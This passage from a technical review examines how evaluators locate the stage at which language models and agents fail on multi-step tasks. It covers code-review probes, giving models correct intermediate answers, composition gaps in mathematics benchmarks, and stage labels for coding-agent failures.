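The two measures give conflicting results for the older benchmarks. CodeReviewer has lower perplexity than CodeReview-New, which suggests that the models had seen more of it, but the models were worse at predicting its exact five-token sequences, which suggests the opposite. Lin and colleagues propose that older reviews were common early in training and newer ones later, so the models learned the general patterns of the older reviews and the exact wording of the newer ones. That may be right, but they have no independent evidence for it. The two benchmarks also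 contain different comments and code, which could differ in predictability for many other reasons.

Lin and colleagues averaged their measure of memorisation over whole benchmarks, but their explanation is about particular edits that models got right despite missing a probe. Even a perfect measure would need to be applied to those edits. They could check the explanation by comparing how well each model predicts the developer's revision on the comments where it made such an edit and on the comments where its edit failed, controlling for the edit's length and how much of it is copied.

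A cleaner approach is to use material that a model can't have seen. Xiang and colleagues did this by choosing contest problems released after the training data for both their models ended. Lin and colleagues considered doing the same for code review but judged it hard to sustain, because new reviews take time to accumulate and the next generation of models may train on them.

### Other reasons why misses and failures go together

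Llama-3.1-70B's edits failed more often when it missed a probe, but this doesn't show that misunderstanding the comment caused the failures. A hard comment can cause both a missed probe and a failed edit. Edit length probably matters too, since the edits in the benchmark change between 2 and 827 characters. A long edit has more chances to differ from the developer's, and it often affects more lines, which makes the localisation question harder. Comparing edits of similar length would remove some of this effect.

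Exact match also counts some valid edits as failures because they differ from the developer's, which can make the probes look less informative than they are. If a fifth of Llama's 447 failures were valid edits, and it missed probes on these as often as on its exact matches, it would have missed a probe on 83% of its real failures, compared with the reported 76.5% of all 447.

The same strictness can also create a false connection between failing the probe and failing the edit. In the Python example, a model that followed the reviewer's other suggestion could write a good edit and still be marked wrong on both the edit and the localisation probe, because the gold answer for each comes from the developer's version.

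Scoring a revision by its similarity to the developer's would penalise an unusual but valid one. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) uses such a score, along with 18 judge models that each count one kind of quality problem. *TREAT* (2025) describes the same flaw in scoring for the related task of writing review comments, where GPT-5 can get little credit for a detailed and useful comment if the human reviewer wrote a poor one.

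An experiment that varies the clarity of comments gives better evidence about cause and effect. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) used a language model to rewrite unclear review comments and tested the effect on code edits. Exact matches rose from 408 to 463 with the curated comments, so clearer wording probably helped with some edits. The study's comments may still contain noise, though, so the result is limited evidence about the 900 comments that Lin and colleagues selected by hand.

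Lin and colleagues could test their explanation more directly with the edits they already have. They could compare each edit with the old code to check whether a model that missed the localisation probe also changed the wrong lines. If Llama-3.1-70B chose line 2 in the probe but, like the developer, changed line 4 in its edit, then a mistake about location can't be why the edit failed.

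## What can be learned by giving the model the correct intermediate answers?

When a model answers the localisation probe incorrectly and its edit also fails, an evaluator can test whether the localisation error contributed to the failure by telling the model which lines to change and asking for the edit again. The effect of this intervention is the fall in the error rate.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a definition that suits this test. Let $e$ be 1 if an output is wrong and 0 if it is acceptable. A system is sensitive to an intervention $I_j$ at stage $j$ if

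$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[e(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[e(Y^{I_j})] \neq 0,$$

where $Y$ is the ordinary output, $Y^{I_j}$ is the output after the intervention, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tasks. If a model fails 50% of edits by itself and 40% when it knows the correct lines, $\Delta$ is 10 percentage points. Boman's stages are parts of the process that runs a model, such as splitting text into tokens, but the interventions include inserting correct intermediate text before the final answer, much as gold help does. The paper proposes experiments and doesn't report any.

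Boman warns that a positive $\Delta$ doesn't make a stage the unique root cause, because stages interact and changing one also changes what the later ones receive. For example, Model C from earlier is weak at two stages, the change type and the solution. Perfecting either would raise its score from 22.5% to 45%, so both have a $\Delta$ of 22.5 points and neither is the unique cause.

### When two stages are broken

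Perfecting both of Model C's weak stages would raise its score by 67.5 points, to 90%. The gains from perfecting each stage alone add up to only 45 points. The other 22.5 points come from tasks where the model gets both the change type and the code wrong. On these tasks, fixing one mistake leaves the other in place, so an evaluator who tried one fix at a time would see no improvement and might conclude that neither stage mattered.

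Li, Song and colleagues (2026) deliberately created failures like this in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*. Four copies of a small model worked together on arithmetic problems. One planned, two solved parts of the problem, and one combined the results. Suppose the solvers should report 12 and 30, which the last copy adds, but both report wrong numbers.

| Repair | Numbers the last agent receives | Final answer |
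|---|---|---|
| None | 15 and 35 | 50 |
| First solver only | 12 and 35 | 47 |
| Second solver only | 15 and 30 | 45 |
| Both solvers | 12 and 30 | 42 (correct) |

Conversely, if two agents look for the same bug and only one of them has to find it, repairing either is enough, and adding up the gains from the separate repairs counts each failure twice. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction can recover the final outcome, so each failure has a single cause only by definition.

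Li and colleagues planted eight failures that needed two repairs together, eight that either of two repairs could fix, and eight with a single fault. Testing one repair at a time solved none of the cases that needed two, while testing pairs as well identified the right repairs in all 24. This isn't surprising, since they had planted the faults and had the correct messages ready. Testing pairs also takes many runs on longer tasks, because a task with ten stages has 45 pairs.

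Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this problem before today's language models existed. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), they examined a system that captioned images in three steps: it listed words for what was in the image, composed possible captions from those words, and chose the best one. They paid people online to correct each step's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version.

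| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of words | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the list of words to matter more than the choice of caption. But the comparison favours the caption choice because it is the last step, so a person who picks the best caption is effectively supplying the final answer.

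Correcting an intermediate result can make the final output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the system had wrongly listed "computer" among the words. After people corrected the list, the caption described a person, because the component that wrote captions assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses. So a stage may still be faulty even if correcting its result doesn't improve the final output.

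### Separating repairs from lucky reruns

A failed attempt may succeed on a retry without any help, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) measured this in teams of AI agents. A judge model found local mistakes in failed runs, and the researchers restarted each run from the mistake twice, once with the mistake left in and once with a correction. They used 50 failed runs for each combination of system and task. The table shows four of their seven combinations.

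| System | Task | Rescued by rerunning alone | Rescued with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat | Olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat | School mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| MrlX | Research questions | 9.5% | 5.8% |

In school mathematics, giving MathChat corrections fixed only 7.3 percentage points more of its failures than rerunning it without them, and the uncertainty interval for that difference includes zero. Without that comparison, an evaluator would have credited the corrections with fixing almost half of the failures.

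Chance also makes it harder to interpret the results of giving models correct intermediate answers for code edits. In *Loc2Repair*, three models attempted the same 500 SWE-bench problems with and without a list of the files that the developers had changed. The list raised the share solved from 44.7% to 52.4%. With the list, 230 failures became successes, but 114 successes became failures. There was only one run per condition, so some changes in both directions were probably luck. The net gain of 116 is about 14% of the 830 original failures. Counting all 230 new successes would make finding the right files look about twice as important.

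Even with the correct files, 714 of the 1,500 attempts failed. *Beyond Localization* (2026) found that success stayed below 50% when systems received the correct locations, and that the repair itself then became the main difficulty. In *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which covers mobile apps, models that received the correct files solved at most 5.69% of all problems, although they usually edited the right file when the fix involved only one. They may still have changed the wrong lines within those files.

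### How Scaffolded Task Design finds a bottleneck

STaD, the method that An and colleagues developed, stands for Scaffolded Task Design. In education, scaffolding is support that a teacher gradually removes as a learner improves. STaD works the other way round, adding help until the model succeeds:

1. A strong "teacher" model splits a problem into steps and answers each one.
2. The teacher rewrites the problem to include the answer to the first step, then the first two, and so on. It never reveals the last step.
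3. The teacher attempts every rewritten version. If it gets any of them wrong, An and colleagues discard the problem, since one of the intermediate answers may be wrong.
4. The model under test attempts the original problem and, if it fails, the rewritten versions. The smallest number of revealed answers that lets it succeed is $k$.

A model that needs no help has $k = 0$. If a model fails every version, An and colleagues call the problem intractable for it. They call the steps revealed at level $k$ the bottleneck.

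In the egg problem from earlier, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each.

| $k$ | What the problem reveals | What remains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing extra | 3 + 4, 16 − 7, 9 × 2 | Wrong |
| 1 | She uses 7 eggs | 16 − 7, 9 × 2 | Wrong |
| 2 | She has 9 eggs left to sell | 9 × 2 | $18 (correct) |

An and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and tested six Qwen, Llama and Granite models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), Math-Hard (competition mathematics) and the arithmetic part of Test of Time (dates and durations). Without help, the models solved 78% to 94% of GSM8K, 25% to 46% of Math-Hard and 18% to 46% of Test of Time. An and colleagues assigned each step to a skill, such as calendar arithmetic, to compare bottlenecks across problems.

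Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B scored almost the same on Test of Time (31.84% and 32.46%) but needed help with different problems. The table shows the number of problems for two common combinations of skills. One is finding when people are free to meet and counting the possible times. The other is converting units and calculating with durations.

| Problems | Model | Solved alone | Solved with help | Intractable |
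|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting times (65) | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 46 | 15 |
| Meeting times (65) | Granite-3.3-8B | 7 | 53 | 5 |
| Units and durations (61) | Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 32 | 1 |
| Units and durations (61) | Granite-3.3-8B | 13 | 48 | 0 |

Without the correct intermediate answers, Qwen was much better than Granite at units and durations, while Granite benefited more from being given those answers on meeting times. The overall scores don't show this difference, but separate scores for each type of problem would have shown Qwen's advantage without giving either model the intermediate answers.

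### What the bottleneck means

If a model makes the same mistakes with and without help, $k$ marks the last step that it gets wrong, although An and colleagues describe the bottleneck as the earliest point at which reasoning fails. On the egg problem, a model that can't subtract and a model that can neither add nor subtract both have $k = 2$, because knowing that 9 eggs are left removes the need for either skill. Asking for 3 + 4 in an isolated probe would distinguish the two models. An and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative help makes it harder to attribute failures to individual skills.

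*DiagLoop* (2026) instead repairs only the earliest stage that fails its checks and lets the model continue. If the continuation passes, the paper calls this "consistent with a stage-local bottleneck", which is suitably cautious.

Cumulative help can also make a weakness in one skill look like trouble combining skills. On Test of Time, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time with help finding when both people were free, and 44% of the time when it also had help counting the possible meeting times. An and colleagues conclude that such failures often come from interactions between skills. But when they tested counting separately, the model got only 29% of the steps right, so it may just be bad at counting meeting times.

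The isolated scores are also flawed. On GSM8K, the six models correctly answered only 11% to 29% of the steps that involved extracting quantities from the text, although they solved most of the complete problems. They could hardly have solved those without extracting the quantities, so the low scores must be partly due to problems with the isolated questions or their scoring.

The label "intractable" can also be misleading, because the teacher never reveals the last step. In the problems about units and durations, that step is to put the answer into JSON, a structured text format. Llama-3.2-3B failed 36 of the 61 problems at every level of help, including the level where only the formatting remained. It also had the lowest score of the six models on isolated formatting steps, 38%. Many of these problems may therefore have been labeled intractable because the model failed at formatting.

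Giving the model intermediate answers also changes the prompt's wording, which might by itself make a problem easier. An and colleagues checked this by taking problems that three models had solved only with the revealed answers and replacing those answers with placeholders such as "[VALUE]". Accuracy fell from 100% to between 7.6% and 14.4%. They conclude that the gains came from the intermediate answers.

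This control is weakened because a rewritten problem can lose information from the original. In an example from the teacher's instructions, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs, and raises its value by 150%. The rewritten version gives his total spending as $130,000 and the increase as $120,000, but leaves out the cost of repairs and the percentage. If placeholders replaced the $130,000 and $120,000, nobody could work out his profit.

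A fairer control would leave the original problem intact and add help from a different problem. *SHERLOC* (2026), which gives coding agents a diagnosis of where a bug is, includes a control with shuffled diagnoses. These lowered the share of problems solved in nine of ten settings, so the real diagnoses don't help merely by adding structured text to the prompt.

The results depend on how the teacher splits the problem. An and colleagues also publish a five-step version of the egg problem, which starts from the 16 eggs, subtracts three, subtracts four, states how many are left, and multiplies by the price. This version has no addition step, and a model that succeeded once it was given the answer that 9 eggs were left would have $k = 3$ instead of 2.

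An and colleagues repeated the Test of Time analysis with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher. On average, Opus and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 3.7 of each model's five most frequent bottlenecks. They take this as evidence that the bottlenecks are real skill gaps. But the two teachers disagreed about the single most frequent bottleneck for five of the six models. It was usually scheduling when gpt-oss-120b was the teacher, and understanding dates and times written in ordinary language when Opus was. For those five models, a developer who could fix only one weakness would choose a different one depending on the teacher.

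The teacher also affects which problems remain in the test. The check in step 3 removed 42% of Math-Hard, and Granite-3.3-8B scored almost 10 points higher on the remaining problems than on the full set. The bottlenecks reported for Math-Hard were therefore measured on an easier subset.

### Bad inputs and bad use of good inputs

When a stage produces a poor result, its input may have been wrong, or it may have used a correct input badly. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, examined this in a system that looks for security flaws in C and C++ code. One model flags a suspicious function and predicts the type of weakness, a second points to the vulnerable line, and a third explains the flaw. Le and Huynh distinguish three kinds of fault:

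- A **construction** fault occurs when a stage produces a bad result, such as the wrong line.
- A **transfer** fault occurs when useful information gets lost between stages. For example, the second model may have found two lines almost equally likely, but the explainer receives only one and treats it as certain.
- In a **consumption** fault, a stage ignores or misuses a good result, for example by inventing a flaw that the line doesn't contain.

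To separate these faults, they gave the explainer either predicted or correct information about 50 vulnerable functions. Two people rated the explanations without seeing which information the explainer had received. The first three ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information given with the function | Evidence support | Consistency with weakness type | Correct root cause | Explanations with unsupported claims |
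|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 90% |
| Predicted line | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.34 | 90% |
| Predicted line and type | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 86% |
| Correct line and type | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.86 | 87% |

Giving the explainer the predicted type as well as the predicted line produced no significant improvement. Its consistency rating was much higher when it received the correct line and type, so it can use such information, and the predictions were at least part of the problem.

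However, the explainer could have achieved much of this improvement by repeating what it had been told. The root-cause rating is more informative because the explainer had to work out the cause itself. That rating stayed low, and its increase over the predicted-line condition wasn't statistically significant after Le and Huynh corrected for 15 comparisons. Nearly nine in ten explanations still contained unsupported claims, which is good evidence of consumption faults in this explainer. The explainer is small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and wrote only one explanation per function in each condition.

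The comparison can't distinguish construction faults from transfer faults, because the correct information both replaces the bad result and removes the need to pass on any uncertainty about it. To test for transfer faults, an evaluator could keep the predicted line but also give the explainer the alternatives and their scores. Le and Huynh recommend passing on this information but didn't test whether it helps. They also changed the line and the type together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Supplying the correct line with the predicted type, and the predicted line with the correct type, would separate their effects.

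## Can a model pass every step and still fail the whole task?

On about 105 of the 900 comments (12%), Llama-3.1-70B passed every CodeReviewQA probe but its edit didn't match the developer's. Evaluators call this share the composition gap. It doesn't show that the model had trouble combining the stages, because no probe tested whether it could write the code, and exact match rejects some valid edits. Studies designed to measure the gap have had the same two problems.

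### From two-hop questions to composed functions

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 as the "compositionality gap". They asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often answered incorrectly even when they could supply each fact separately.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) extended the test to newer models and 18 kinds of short task. Each task combines two functions, such as $f$, which turns a book into its author, and $g$, which turns an author into a year of birth. A model shows the gap on a book if it gets $x \to f(x)$ and $f(x) \to g(f(x))$ right but $x \to g(f(x))$ wrong. It might correctly name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and give 1971 as Boyne's year of birth, but give a different year when asked for the author's year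 of birth from the book's title alone.

The table shows the gap on four of the tasks, as a share of the examples where the model got both steps right.

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

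Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement shrank with size and stopped between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The prompts asked for the final answer straight away, so ordinary models couldn't write down the author before giving the year. The reasoning models could use 2,000 tokens before answering. Part of the gap in the ordinary models may therefore come from having to do two steps without writing anything down. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about what caused o4-mini's improvement, since OpenAI doesn't publish how the model works.

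They also used a method that translates a small Llama model's intermediate activations into words. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared partway through. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director usually didn't appear, even when the model got the year right. So a model may skip the steps that the evaluator tested, and the same may happen in a code edit.

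*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on AI agents, defines the gap more loosely, as the difference between a model's success rates on the subtasks and on the whole task. By that definition, a model that scores 90% on each of two subtasks and 80% on the whole task has a gap. But if it failed the two subtasks on different problems, it passed both on only 80% of the problems, and it may never have passed both and failed the whole task.

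### OracleLadder's stricter test

Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition in OracleLadder, their test on 354 mathematics problems: a model must still fail the whole problem when given the correct answers to the intermediate steps. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote a "roadmap" for each problem that lists the intermediate questions and their answers, with an average of 2.2 tested steps. A program checks all answers by symbolic algebra, so equivalent formulas should count as correct.

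Each model gets eight attempts at every step alone, and eight attempts at the whole problem under each of three conditions:

1. The problem with no help.
2. The problem with the list of steps.
3. The problem with the list of steps and their correct answers.

One correct attempt out of eight counts as a pass. A problem belongs to the composition gap if the model passes every tested step but fails the whole problem in all 24 attempts. The table gives the number of problems in each category. Two of the six models are versions of Qwen3-8B-Base that Wang and colleagues trained further, one with rewards for correct final answers and the other with rewards for both correct final answers and correct steps.

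| Model | Solved without help | Passed all steps, solved with help | Passed all steps, never solved | Failed a step, solved with help | Failed a step, never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 65 | 171 | 11 | 31 |
| Qwen, trained on final answers | 106 | 53 | 155 | 11 | 29 |
| Qwen, trained on steps too | 96 | 59 | 167 | 10 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 47 | 118 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 59 | 171 | 15 | 57 |
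| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 31 | 125 | 9 | 46 |

The fourth column is the composition gap. It covers 33% to 48% of the problems and is the largest group of failures for every model. After GPT-5.5 reviewed the grading to remove errors, the range is 24% to 37%.

Wang and colleagues also ran controls to check that the roadmaps helped because of their content. They replaced the roadmap with one from another problem, or with general advice to break the problem into smaller parts. In a third control, they kept the right steps but attached wrong answers. The table shows how many problems three of the models solved.

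| Help given | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 52 | 161 |
| Roadmap from another problem | 56 | 48 | 163 |
| General advice | 72 | 60 | 164 |
| Correct steps | 107 | 94 | 183 |
| Correct steps with wrong answers | 103 | 73 | 187 |
| Correct steps with correct answers | 121 | 100 | 194 |

The correct steps helped all six models significantly more than the wrong roadmap or the general advice did, which is good evidence that the models benefited from information about the particular problem. The answers mattered less, and for three of the six models, including gpt-oss-20b, the difference between correct and wrong answers was small enough to be due to chance. These three models may have reworked the steps themselves instead of relying on the answers in the prompt.

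A limit on response length can also make a model fail the whole task after passing its steps, because a full solution takes more tokens than a single step. In an earlier run with a limit of 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.1 never solved 213 of the problems. That number fell to 171 with the 16,384-token limit used for the tables above.

### How the choice of problems and steps affects the gap

Wang and colleagues selected the 354 problems by filtering a set of 2,000, so they are not a random sample. GPT-5.4 produced usable roadmaps for 1,024 of the 2,000. Of those, Qwen3-8B-Base failed 731 in all eight attempts but solved each of their tested steps at least once. The 354 are the ones with at least two tested steps.

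The benchmark therefore contains only problems on which one model had already passed the steps and failed the whole. A gap of 48% for that model doesn't mean it would show the gap on 48% of mathematics problems. The selection probably raises the figures for the other models too, since if one model finds a problem's steps easy and the rest hard, other models are likely to as well. Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with each of the other models and found that the ranking stayed fairly stable. But they selected from the same 354 problems each time, so this check can't remove the effect of the original selection.

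They also ran the test on problems from MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, without requiring the model to have solved the steps. They kept problems that Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the base model, failed in four attempts with its reasoning mode off. The composition gap fell to 0 of 35 problems from MATH500 and 1 of 38 from AIME.

The model still failed 13 of the MATH500 problems and 20 of the AIME problems at every level of help. The roadmaps had about five tested steps per problem, and the model could solve only 29% of the MATH500 steps and 38% of the AIME steps when tested on each step separately. It failed at least one step of nearly every problem, so almost all of its failures counted toward the last column of the first table rather than the composition gap.

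Changing which model writes the roadmap can have the same effect on the original problems. Wang and colleagues had a second model, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 of them, then tested gpt-oss-20b again. Under GPT-5.4's roadmaps, twelve of the 39 had been in gpt-oss-20b's composition gap. None of the twelve stayed there under Inkling's, and eleven moved to "failed a step, never solved". Inkling wrote about seven tested steps per problem, and gpt-oss-20b solved only 53% of them alone, compared with 94% of GPT-5.4's. The comparison favors GPT-5.4's steps, because Qwen3-8B-Base had already solved all of them during selection.

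Whether help leads to a solution depends much less on which roadmap is used. In a larger comparison of 53 problems, gpt-oss-20b had the same result on 83% of problems whichever author's steps it was given, and on 87% when it was given both steps and answers. Wang and colleagues recommend using these results to compare roadmaps by different authors, and comparing composition gaps only when the roadmaps have a similar number of steps.

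### One success in eight attempts

Passing a step once in eight attempts is a low standard. Suppose a problem has three steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. The chance that it passes all three steps when tested separately, and the chance that it gets all three right in a single attempt at least once in eight, are

$$\left(1 - 0.7^8\right)^3 \approx 0.84 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \left(1 - 0.3^3\right)^8 \approx 0.20.$$

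The model passes every step on 84% of such problems but solves the whole problem on only 20%. Even if combining the results took no skill, it would pass every step and then fail the whole problem when working without help on about two thirds of them, because it is unreliable on each step and must get them all right in the same attempt. A stricter pass mark would remove most of this effect. If a pass required five correct attempts out of eight, the model would pass a given step only 6% of the time.

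This explanation works for the selection of the problems, which compared separate steps with unaided attempts at the whole task. It can't explain a failure when the prompt supplies every intermediate answer, because the model no longer has to get those steps right. If the model uses the answers, its 30% success rates no longer matter, and the failure has to come from the last step, something missing from the roadmap, or the grading. The control with wrong answers suggests some models might ignore the supplied answers and redo the steps, in which case they could still get one wrong.

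### Failures with every answer supplied

Wang and colleagues never test the last step by itself, since its answer is the answer to the problem. A model that "passes every step" has therefore passed every step except the last, which may contain the hardest mathematics in the problem. If a model gets that step right in 8% of attempts, it will fail all eight attempts about half of the time. This would look like a failure to combine results, but it could equally be a failure at a hard last step that nobody tested.

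The roadmaps can also leave out other steps. Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that the Qwen model trained on steps had never solved and judged why it failed.

| Judgement | Problems |
|---|---|
| The roadmap omits a step that the solution needs | 50 |
| The reference answer is wrong, garbled or ambiguous | 26 |
| The model genuinely failed to combine the steps | 18 |
| The problem is beyond the model | 5 |
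| A step doesn't make sense by itself | 1 |

If this sample is typical, genuine failures of composition would account for about 34 of the 189 problems the model never solved, or about 10% of the benchmark, compared with the 47% in the model's composition gap. But the judgements were difficult, and the two raters agreed on only 67 of the 100 problems. A problem counted as a genuine failure only if both raters said so, which would tend to lower the estimate.

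Wang and colleagues then reran the 18 genuine failures under the same three conditions. The same model solved 11 of them at least once, including six without any help. Evidently, eight failures in a row did not mean that the model was unable to solve them.

In a later rerun, they supplied all the intermediate answers and graded the responses by hand. They used Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b because the original model was no longer available. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 problems at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all of them. Fourteen of the 18 had a flaw in the reference answer or its required format. One problem asked for the largest palindrome of a certain kind, and its reference answer was 4884 instead of 49894. In all eight attempts at another problem, Qwen3-8B gave the correct maximum and then the correct points where it occurs, but the grading program read only the points and marked every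 attempt wrong.

Qwen3-8B failed two problems in all eight attempts. The intermediate answers supplied for one of them were wrong. Qwen3-8B followed those answers. In several of its attempts, gpt-oss-20b identified a contradiction, and it solved the problem in seven of eight.

The other is a clean example of the composition gap. The goal is to find an area, and the problem has two tested steps. Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts. When it was then given both answers, it still gave the area as 5 or 65/4 every time. The correct area is 19/4, which gpt-oss-20b found in six of eight attempts from the same information. On a third problem, Qwen3-8B solved the steps every time but the whole problem only once. These cases show that a model can solve every tested step and still fail the whole task, but they don't support a high estimate of how often this happens.

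The range of 24% to 37%, which excludes grading errors, is probably still too high. GPT-5.5's review and the human audit had 74 problems in common. At least one of the two flagged grading errors in 29 of these, but they agreed on only six. The correction also leaves in problems with incomplete roadmaps, the most common fault the human raters found.

A small experiment with code suggests how much incomplete roadmaps might matter. Wang and colleagues used helper functions, small pieces of the full program, as the steps for ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They accepted a roadmap only if a complete program built from it passed the tests, so it couldn't omit anything essential. Qwen3-8B passed in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41.2% with a plan and descriptions of the functions, and 88.8% with working versions of the functions. With the working functions, it solved all ten problems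 at least once, so its composition gap was zero. However, only 10 of 31 candidate problems produced an acceptable roadmap, and these may have been the easier ones.

### High accuracy on single steps

In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used longer solutions and a stronger model. Their benchmark contains 449 university homework and exam problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering, with the instructors' solutions. Gemini 3 Flash got 55% of the problems right. Gao and colleagues divided the solutions into steps, about 11 for each text-only problem, and tested Gemini on the steps of the problems it had failed. At each step, they gave Gemini the original problem, the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the next question.

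The model's accuracy was typically 80% to 90% at each position in the solution. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because it has difficulty reaching correct intermediate results and retaining them through a long solution, rather than because it cannot carry out single steps.

But if the steps are independent, a model that is 80% to 90% accurate on each step gets all 11 steps of a solution right in only 9% to 31% of attempts. Ordinary errors on single steps would therefore be enough to explain most of the failures.

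The average could also hide steps that the model can't do at all. If each failed problem had one impossible step out of 11 and the model always got the others right, its average accuracy would be 91%, or 82% with two impossible steps. Averages for each position don't show whether the model makes occasional errors on any step or always fails the same step in a given problem. Gao and colleagues ran every step eight times, so the results for individual steps would show which is more common.

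Gao and colleagues' other experiments fit the idea of a few hard steps fairly well. Giving Gemini a single step and the answer to that step raised its final accuracy nearly as much as giving it a long series of earlier questions without answers. Answers helped most for steps in the middle of the solution, where they say the most error-prone work tends to be.

In OracleLadder, by contrast, the steps without answers provided most of the benefit. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B was right in 37.9% of attempts when given the steps alone and 38.2% when also given their answers. The difference may come from how much of the plan the models saw. Wang and colleagues showed every step before the last, while Gao and colleagues showed the questions only up to a certain point, so Gemini often had to work out the remaining steps itself.

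### When one part interferes with another

Combining the parts of a task can make each one harder, even if a model handles each part reliably on its own. The product model from earlier gives a rough check for this, because it predicts how fast the success rate should fall if the parts don't affect one another.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, tested this with CompWoB+, a set of artificial web pages that each combine several simple components. The team used 100 tasks for each number of components from three to eight. If a model completes 85% of three-component tasks, and components succeed or fail independently, its success rate on each component is $0.85^{1/3}$, or about 95%. It should then complete $0.85^{8/3}$, or about 65%, of eight-component tasks.

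| Model | Success with three components | Predicted with eight | Actual with eight | With eight, after practice on parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% | 88% |

Both models scored 46 points lower than independence predicts. That prediction assumes the components in the larger tasks are no harder than those in the smaller ones, so scores on single components would make a better baseline, but the shortfall is still large.

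The last column shows the success rates after the models first practised on parts of the page. Each model picks a smaller goal and the relevant part of the page, tries an action there, and runs a script to check whether it worked. It then attempts the full task with its successful actions as examples. Success rose almost to the level expected if success on each component were independent, which suggests that the models could handle the components and that the crowded page was the problem. But the practice also gave them retries and checked examples, which would probably have helped on any page.

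In tasks where each step changes the world, an early step can succeed and still leave a bad starting point for the next. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated household robot in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. They first tested the robot's skills separately, starting each from a clean scene taken from a human demonstration. The robot picked up the object in 28 of 29 trials, opened the door in all 7, and moved to the right place in 27 of 35. Across all skills, it succeeded in 87% of trials.

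They then had the robot carry out ten complete chores, such as making popcorn or putting shoes on a rack, with each skill starting wherever the previous one had ended. In one round, the robot succeeded in only 43% of its attempts at single skills and finished only one of the ten chores. Some of that drop comes from the robot repeatedly attempting the same difficult step, since each failed attempt is counted separately.

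The fact that the robot finished only one chore is weak evidence of interference, because the chores needed between 4 and 26 steps. At 87% per step, the product model predicts only about two finished chores out of ten. The share of steps completed is more informative. Over three rounds, the robot completed 19.5% of the planned steps on average, but at 87% per step with no retries, it would have completed about 45% before its first failure. The comparison is rough, since the separate tests were small and Rui and colleagues scored the two kinds of run differently.

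One cause is that a skill can meet its own goal without leaving the robot ready for the next skill. The robot might move until it can see the radio across the room, which counts as reaching the area, but still be too far away to press the button. Rui and colleagues changed the check so that the robot had to be within arm's reach before going on. It then made 99 attempts to move into position instead of 74, and finished one chore, turning on the radio, when it had finished none with the old check.

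## Where do coding agents fail when whole attempts are labelled by stage, and how reliable are the labels?

A coding agent leaves a record of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the edits it made, and evaluators use this record to label failed attempts by stage.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, labelled 342 failures by hand, using a random sample of 150 SWE-bench problems that at least one of three tools had failed. The labels recorded whether each failure happened while finding the code, repairing it, or testing and revising the repair. All three tools ran the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and solved about half of the benchmark, but they tended to fail at different stages. Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps, tended to fail early by picking the wrong code. The other two, which let the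 model choose its next action, more often got stuck in loops during the repair. A stage label therefore describes the model together with the software around it.

Going through hundreds of records by hand is slow, so larger studies use fixed rules, a judge model, or both.

### Comparing an attempt with the developers' fix

The rule that Kim and colleagues use for coding agents relies on recall, the share of the relevant items that the agent found. For files, it is

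$$R_{\text{search}} = \frac{|F^* \cap F|}{|F^*|},$$

where $F^*$ is the set of files that the developers' fix changed and $F$ is the set that the agent opened. Read recall and edit recall are the same calculation for the functions that the agent read and edited. The rule checks the three in order and stops at the first one below 0.5.

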